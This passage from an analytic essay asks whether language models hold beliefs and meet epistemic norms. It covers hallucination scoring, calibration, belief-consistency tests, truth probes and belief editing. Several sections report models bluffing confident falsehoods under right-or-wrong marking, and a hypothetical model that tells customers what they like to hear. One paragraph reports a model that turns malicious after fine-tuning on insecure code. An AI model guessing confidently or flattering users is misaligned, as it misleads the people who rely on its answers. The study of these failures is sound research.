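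The same calculation determined how seriously an animal should take a rustle. GPT-4 seems to have relied on the base rates of its training environment in a test where strange sentences were common, like an animal that still uses its old base rate after being moved overnight to a more dangerous place. An animal with no way of noticing the move has a good excuse, but GPT-4 didn't need a base rate because the prompt included instructions for decoding the message.

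In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to work through problems in steps, on some of the tasks from their earlier study. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer. They concluded that a teleological explanation has to consider every kind of training a system has been through, whereas their earlier study had considered only next-word prediction.

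*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested later models on all 25 possible shifts. With a brief instruction to reason in steps, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words correctly, and o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4%. All of the words came from the most probable group, so the test can't show whether improbable answers were still harder. But o3-mini made so few errors that base rates can explain little about its performance, at least on words like these.

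### Why models guess

A language model's *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that it states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. Under Dennett's rule, if the model's experience hadn't made the date available, it ought to have had only a small credence in each day of the year. The changing answers suggest that it may have had no settled belief, and that the falsehood arose because it picked one date from many and stated it flatly.

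Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would lead to errors like this even if every text were true. Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of classifying statements as true or false. In the simplest setting, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying statements. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they show that the error rate should be at least about as high as the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthdays. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many don't appear at all, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can infer that there are many still to see.

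These limits apply only to models that match the statistics of their training data. A program with a list of facts and a calculator could answer the questions those covered and say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask why later training doesn't teach language models to do the same, and they blame the tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, and just one gives any credit for "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with even a 5% chance of being correct scores better on average than "I don't know".

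They propose telling a model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and then deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model whose answer has a probability *c* of being correct:

expected score = *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is zero when *c* equals *t* and positive only when *c* is higher. The table shows what happens when *c* is 0.6.

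| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) With the same evidence and confidence, the model should answer under the two more lenient schemes and decline under the other two, but the penalty doesn't change what it ought to believe.

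Human reviewers can also encourage bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reviewers often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to sound confident.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know. Its test has 6,000 questions, and according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence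 Index* (2026).

| Model | Month of report in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |

GPT-6 Astra guessed less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and was no less accurate, so leading models evidently don't have to guess as often as Sol did. Caution and knowledge can improve together, but progress is uneven, since Astra's successor guesses more.

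The hallucination rate doesn't show whether a model ought to have guessed. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Under this scoring, it should answer them all, earning 60 − 40 = 20 points. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it declined none of the 40 questions it got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that could answer nothing correctly would have a rate of zero if it declined every question. To judge the guesses, we would need to know how confident each model was on each question.

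### Which standard applies

A model that bluffs may be doing what its training favoured. If training gives a model's states functions, then the model ought, in a functional sense, to bluff, just as the cautious eater ought to treat safe food as poison. But "the training objective" isn't a single standard, because companies train a model on several objectives in turn. A state that persisted because it helped the model predict forum posts may later persist because it helps the model pass exams.

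A developer's purpose is a different standard from what training selected. A company may want a model that tells its customers the truth, and accidentally train one that tells them what they like to hear. The model then conforms to what training selected but fails at the job the company intended. Similarly, a badly designed lock may operate exactly as its mechanism makes it and still fail to keep anyone out.

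Simion and Christoph Kelp argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its functions. They use this account to explain why trustworthy systems are often safe, just and explainable, and they think it suits AI better than accounts devised for people. The account has a clear advantage for language models, because a system can have such obligations without intentions or a sense of duty.

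But we still have to say which function matters. Suppose a government commissions a model to spread false rumours about an election, and the model does so well. It has met an obligation that comes from its function, although nobody should rely on what it writes. Simion and Kelp could say that it is trustworthy as an instrument of propaganda but not as a source of information. That seems right, but then we object to the model because people need true information about elections, and that need isn't a fact about what the model is for. Papineau's objection about the Mafia applies here too.

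If a model has beliefs, truth and evidence provide a standard for them that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. If it believes that a certain tea cures colds, its belief is false, whatever its developer wanted. But a model may write that the tea works because it is continuing a forum post or playing a character, just as an actor may speak a false line without believing it. Shah and Velleman distinguish believing something from assuming it for the sake of argument, and the truth norm applies only to beliefs. A false sentence in a model's output is weak evidence that the model believes it.

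Simion's account of evidence also raises the practical question of when a model should look something up. Suppose a user asks a model with a search tool who currently holds a ministerial post, and the model answers wrongly from its training data. Searching would have taken one step, and the topic is one where things often change, so the evidence it missed seems closer to Simion's example of a table in plain view than to her example of a letter under the doormat. If so, the model was at fault for not searching, even if its answer fitted everything it had already read.

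These standards can apply at once because they assess different things. We can judge a network's internal states by what training selected them for, a product by what its developer or users want from it, and any beliefs the model has by whether they are true and well supported. When these judgments conflict, it seems a mistake to look for one that overrides the rest. For example, a model that bluffs may work as trained and still be a bad product. If it believes what it writes, it also has a belief it shouldn't have.

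### Calibration, self-correction and guidance

People can judge whether a model's answers are true, just as they can judge whether a pigeon's moves on a chessboard are legal. Evidence of calibration is relevant to whether training has also shaped the model to conform to an epistemic norm. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues show why pre-training tends to produce similar calibration in language models. Scaling down a systematically overconfident model's high probabilities would reduce its loss, so training would normally continue until that no longer helped. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

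This calibration is primarily about text. In the tea example, a model that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated about what people write. It will also be calibrated about the facts, but only where the texts it predicts are mostly correct, as with answers to exam questions. So pre-training seems to make models conform to a norm about evidence in some areas and not others. Later training can weaken this result or, as the lower guessing rates suggest, improve it.

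Training can shape a model in this way without the model taking anything as a reason. Dennett remarks that where spring storms come late, growers should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. Such a tree waits until frost is unlikely, much as a well-trained model declines to answer until an error is unlikely. But only the grower has a reason for this caution, since the tree just has a suitable threshold.

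Self-correction looks like more promising evidence of guidance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correctly counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" after writing out the word and checking each letter. If the written steps produce the answer, R1 is responding to what it finds, as the rabbit did when it saw the blackbird.

Some apparent changes of mind do not work like this. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined points at which two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, changed course while solving mathematics problems. Solutions with such a shift were less likely to be correct. The shifts also did not become more common as the models' uncertainty rose, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. If the shifts were responses to doubt, we would expect them to become more common. These results are a good reason not to take a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider"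 at face value, but models of this size are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 do.

Earlier research cited by Kalai and colleagues found that a model's activations carry information about whether its answers are likely to be correct. A model could therefore carry the information it needs to withhold a doubtful answer but give the answer anyway, without using that information, because training never rewarded withholding.

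The proposed confidence thresholds suggest a way to test whether a model uses a stated standard to decide when to answer. Researchers could give a model the same questions three times, telling it to answer only if it is more than 50%, 75% or 90% confident. A model with a fixed habit of caution would decline to answer about as often each time. If a model instead withheld its least reliable answers first as the threshold rose, it would be adjusting to the standard in the prompt. If it also did this for thresholds that had not appeared in its training, it would be closer to a chess player following rules than to a pigeon trained to produce particular responses.

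Even so, the only standard guiding the model might be to follow the user's instructions. It might adjust just as smoothly if a user told it to sound certain about everything. To show that the model treats evidence as a reason for belief, researchers would have to find that evidence still determines what it takes to be true when an instruction or the prospect of a reward favours saying something else.

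## Tests for belief in language models

Testing whether evidence governs a language model's beliefs first requires a way to tell whether the model has beliefs. An interpretationist asks whether attributing beliefs to the model predicts what it does. A representationalist also looks for an internal state that plays the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein examined what models represent and how they are disposed to act, and found the evidence about action inconclusive.

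### Sixteen questions about one patient

Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a language model and asks how likely it is that the patient has kidney disease. In a separate conversation, the doctor gives the same description and asks whether to screen the patient. If the model has some degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease, that belief should affect both answers.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models in this way, using 500 cases from each of three domains:

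- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a profile from a US national health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a game so far and judges whether a particular player is one.
- **Social science.** The model reads about a survey experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

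Each case came with 16 questions. For three of them, the model had to judge how probable something was, answering with a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen required a decision. In one of these the model set its own standard, and the other twelve set a standard in one of three ways. In one prompt, the model was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, a bet won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point if not. Anyone who wants the best average result should act at the same probability in all three, since 1/(4 + 1) is 20%.

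Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They treated *z* as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is:

log-odds of saying yes = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × (log-odds of *z*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *β*ⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief can never make the model less likely to say yes. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the formula's average prediction is *z*, which ties *z* to the ordinary probability scale.

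The larger *β* is, the more closely a model's decisions follow the belief. Suppose a model is equally likely to screen or not when *z* is 0.2. If *β* is 2, it screens about 75% of patients for whom *z* is 0.3 and about 16% of those for whom *z* is 0.1. If *β* is 6, it screens about 96% of the first group and 1% of the second. The weaker models' decisions followed *z* only loosely, while the stronger models came closer to a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a threshold.

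Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on new ones. They estimated *z* from the three probability answers alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

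The formula also predicted answers in situations it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of setting the standard and predicted answers under the third, did the same with the three domains, or held out one of each at once. For the most capable models, the predictions put almost all the answers in the right order and explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell much further for less capable models, many of which also needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

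### What passing the test requires

Smolin and Wilder partly avoid Dennett's circle between beliefs and desires by telling the model how heavily to weigh each mistake. If the model follows the instruction, differences in how it treats two patients should reflect what it believes about them.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that bets could reveal a model's beliefs, because nobody can pay a model and it might not care about money. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that these problems matter less than they seemed to, since capable models answered questions about hypothetical bets much as their other answers predicted. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

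But a much simpler system could pass part of the test. A short program could use a formula to calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease and compare it with a given threshold. Its answers would fit a single *z* perfectly, yet few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretationism, on which fitting an interpretation is enough for belief, from supplemented versions that add further conditions. Dennett's version requires that attributing beliefs to a system explains it better than treating it as a physical thing or an artefact does. The program fails this condition because its few lines of code explain everything it does. A language model that also judges werewolves and experiments is much harder to explain in that way, so success across all three domains is better evidence of belief than success in one.

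The test also doesn't measure whether a model fits Dennett's rule that a system has the beliefs it ought to have. A model that was sure every healthy patient was ill could score as well as an accurate one if its answers were consistent with each other. To find out whether models believe what they ought to, researchers would have to compare *z* with what the patient's profile supports, for instance by using the rate of disease among similar patients.

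### Whose belief it is

Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this kind of view, called interpretationism, doesn't require a believer to be conscious or intelligent, or to have any particular internal states.

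Goldstein denies that such beliefs are merely "as if" beliefs. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, he compares them to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them. On his view, beliefs likewise exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, whether or not the system has structured internal representations.

The definition doesn't specify which system to interpret. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman look for a system whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things up more finely than necessary. A model as a whole does badly by this standard, since the same weights may produce a cautious doctor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another. Goldstein therefore treats each conversation as roughly its own agent.

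Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree with him about conversations in which one model takes over from another. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and helped steer it towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the internal state, and might finish the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other, whereas on Chalmers's view there is one throughout.

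Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's belief depends on the conversation. They had a model reason about each of 30 cases in each domain five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another. They ran this test on only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither among the most capable.

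It seems sensible to decide separately for each belief whether it belongs to the model or to a single conversation. If a model says in every conversation that Paris is the capital of France, attributing the belief to the model is accurate enough. If it comes to suspect that a player called Jamie is a werewolf while reasoning about one game, the belief belongs to that conversation.

Some agents also keep beliefs from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters whose software stores observations and plans in a file as English sentences, and passes the relevant ones to a language model when the character has to act. They suggest that a character believes something when the file contains a sentence stating it. The file is then close to a literal version of Fodor's belief box, and the believer would be the model and the file together.

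Beckmann and Butlin also consider *personas*, which are stable patterns of apparent beliefs, values and traits that a model can adopt in many conversations. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later work traced such changes to directions in a model's activations. Adding activity along one of these directions made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed the malicious answers. If a persona recurs across conversations, a belief might belong to the persona instead of to any one conversation.

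This possibility complicates attempts to look inside a model for its beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin report, found that a direction marking claims as true or false depends on the persona the model has adopted. Beliefs found this way may therefore belong to the character the model is playing rather than to the model itself.

### Reading a belief from activations

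A probe like the one that read the Othello board can also look for what a model takes to be true. Researchers give the model many statements they know to be true or false, record its activations for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. In a simple version, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

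reading = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

Real models have thousands of activations *h* at each layer, but suppose there are only two, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* is zero. If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 2.5 and the reading is about 0.92. If "Penguins can fly" produces −0.5 and 1, the total is −2 and the reading is about 0.12. The probe's input is only the activations, not the sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim they are thinking about.

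A probe that sorts true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for a belief-like state, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What the state must do | A state that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | One that marks "Paris is in Germany" as true as often as "Paris is in France" |
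| Coherence | Fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | One that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | Represent truth in the same way across subjects | One that marks truths about numbers but not about cities |
| Use | Help to determine what the model writes | One that tracks the truth but has no effect on the model's answers |

Early probes show why accuracy isn't enough to establish that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

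We can test a model's beliefs for coherence even when nobody knows the answer. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues (2022) built a probe largely on this idea. But many other properties are about as coherent as truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give two examples, being both true and easy to check, and being believed by most Westerners.

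A state that tracked what most people write would look like a belief on a test about capitals and penguins, because most people are right about those. It would be wrong about the herbal tea, which 70% of texts falsely describe as a cure for colds. But researchers tend to leave disputed claims like this one out of their tests because they need to know the right answers.

Uniformity is harder to justify as a condition on belief. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a model could represent truth along different directions for positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, but they admit that the criterion is partly for our convenience, since we couldn't easily read beliefs that a model stored in a different way each time. Pautz's imagined twin, whose brain has no separate state for each belief, suggests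 that a creature could fail the criterion and still have beliefs.

They also consider asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable, given its training data and prompt, instead of whether they are true. This would be closer to asking what the model ought to believe. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. This practical choice could mislead us about a model trained on carefully selected falsehoods, which might believe what its evidence supported and still fail the accuracy test.

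### Changing the state

To test whether a model uses a candidate state as a belief, researchers alter the state and check how the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. In a simpler test, Marks and Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true or false, and checked whether this changed the probability that the model would call the statement true.

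Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a stricter account of what such experiments can establish. Researchers start with a simple procedure that the network might be following and match its steps to groups of units in the network. They then change some units and check that the output changes as it would if they had changed the matching step. In the paper's example, a network of 13 units takes four inputs, and one group of units tracks whether the first two inputs match while another tracks whether the last two do. If researchers can match units to steps however they like, they may find representations almost everywhere, so the result depends on which matches they allow.

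Other researchers have tried to implant beliefs. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They found activations in a middle layer that seemed crucial to the model's completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can make the model output "Rome" instead by adjusting that layer. The change also affects related answers, so that a question about how to see the Eiffel Tower produces advice to fly to Rome.

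This looks like a new belief, though not a very deep one. Chalmers cites other researchers who found such edits fragile. When given the words "Rome has a tower called", an altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could both say where it was and name it when asked for a tower in Rome. The edit seems to have changed how the model continues text about the Eiffel Tower without changing what it represents as being in Rome.

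GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and adjusting one layer is a crude way to try to change a belief. Beckmann and Butlin count Slocum and colleagues (2025) among those who have since argued, from evidence about internal operations, that language models can form something like beliefs. A demanding test of an implanted fact would check whether the model uses the fact in problems several steps removed from it, keeps it when challenged, and represents it in the same way as facts learned in the usual way.

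### From concepts to attitudes

Even a successful probe detects only one kind of state. Chalmers wants a system for *thought logging*, which would list everything a model believes, wants and intends as it works. A log entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Such a log would have to record how active concepts combine, because finding that *kill* and *humans* are both active doesn't show whether the model represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. It would also have to record the model's attitude, because a model that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

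Current methods each supply part of this. *Sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to re-describe a model's activations using only a few active units at a time, are good at finding concepts. Researchers at Anthropic applied one to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at once. One unit responds to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the matching activity in Claude, its responses kept returning to the bridge. But fewer than half of the units had a clear interpretation, and finding a unit for the bridge doesn't show what the model believes about it.

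Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to extracting whole propositions. Their probes picked out names and countries in a short text, then matched them, recovering that Greg lives in Italy and not just that the text mentioned Greg and Italy. The method handled only a few kinds of fact, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, but it often misreports or leaves out what led to the answer.

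*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a way to sort attitudes by their functions. Researchers list the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and check which list a candidate state satisfies. If it satisfies only the list for beliefs, they conclude that it is a belief. The test relies on the functional role that representationalists already appeal to, so it does not determine what the belief is about.

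Probes also miss most of what we ordinarily call beliefs. A person believes that Paris is in France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a network, a standing belief like this would be stored in the weights, while the activations would hold only what the model is judging at the moment. So a probe can detect a model judging that Paris is in France, but we have to infer the standing belief from how reliably the judgement appears.

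### What only the training history can show

Smolin and Wilder call *z* a degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease. It could instead be a degree of belief that a typical medical text would describe the patient as having the disease. If the two matched in all 500 cases, the model would give the same 16 answers under either reading. A probe has the same problem when truth and common opinion coincide in all of its examples. Intervening on a state shows its current effects, which may also fit both readings.

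According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on why training kept that state. A trained network and a duplicate that arose by chance would get the same results on all of these tests, even though only the first has a training history. Chalmers accepts that content may depend on a system's surroundings, and he lists the system's history among the facts an interpreter could use. Where those facts are missing, he suggests using narrower descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". A defender of teleosemantics couldn't always do this, because a state with no history of selection would have no content to describe.

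Researchers could supply some of the missing facts by training a small model themselves. They would write its training texts, which would let them control both what is true in an invented world and what most people in it say. They would save copies of the model throughout training, and use probes and interventions to find a state that seems to mark claims as true. They would then fine-tune the model on 1,000 questions, with common opinion right about 900 and wrong about 100. The model would earn 1 point for each answer that matches the facts and lose 1 for each that doesn't.

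If the state determined every answer, the model would earn 1,000 points if the state tracked the truth and 900 − 100 = 800 if it tracked common opinion, so training would favour tracking the truth. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers would reward answers that matched common opinion, and training would favour tracking common opinion instead. If common opinion were right about all 1,000 questions, both kinds of state would earn 1,000 points and training would favour neither, just as selection in Fodor's pond would not favour tracking flies over tracking small dark things.

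The scores show only what training would favour, so the researchers would also have to check why the state persisted. They could scramble the state at each saved stage of training and see which questions the model started getting wrong. They could also repeat the training with the state's link to the truth broken and see whether the state still survived. If it survived only when it tracked the truth, and scrambling it caused the most new errors on the 100 questions where common opinion was wrong, they would have good evidence that training kept the state because it tracked the truth.

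Researchers still couldn't rule out every rival explanation. If people had checked all 1,000 answers, the state might have persisted because it tracked what people can check. Some questions would need rewards that depended directly on the facts, such as whether a program ran or a simulated bridge stayed up. Drawing conclusions about a leading commercial model from a small one would also be risky. To study the commercial model directly, researchers would need its training data, its rewards and copies saved during training, which usually only its developer has.
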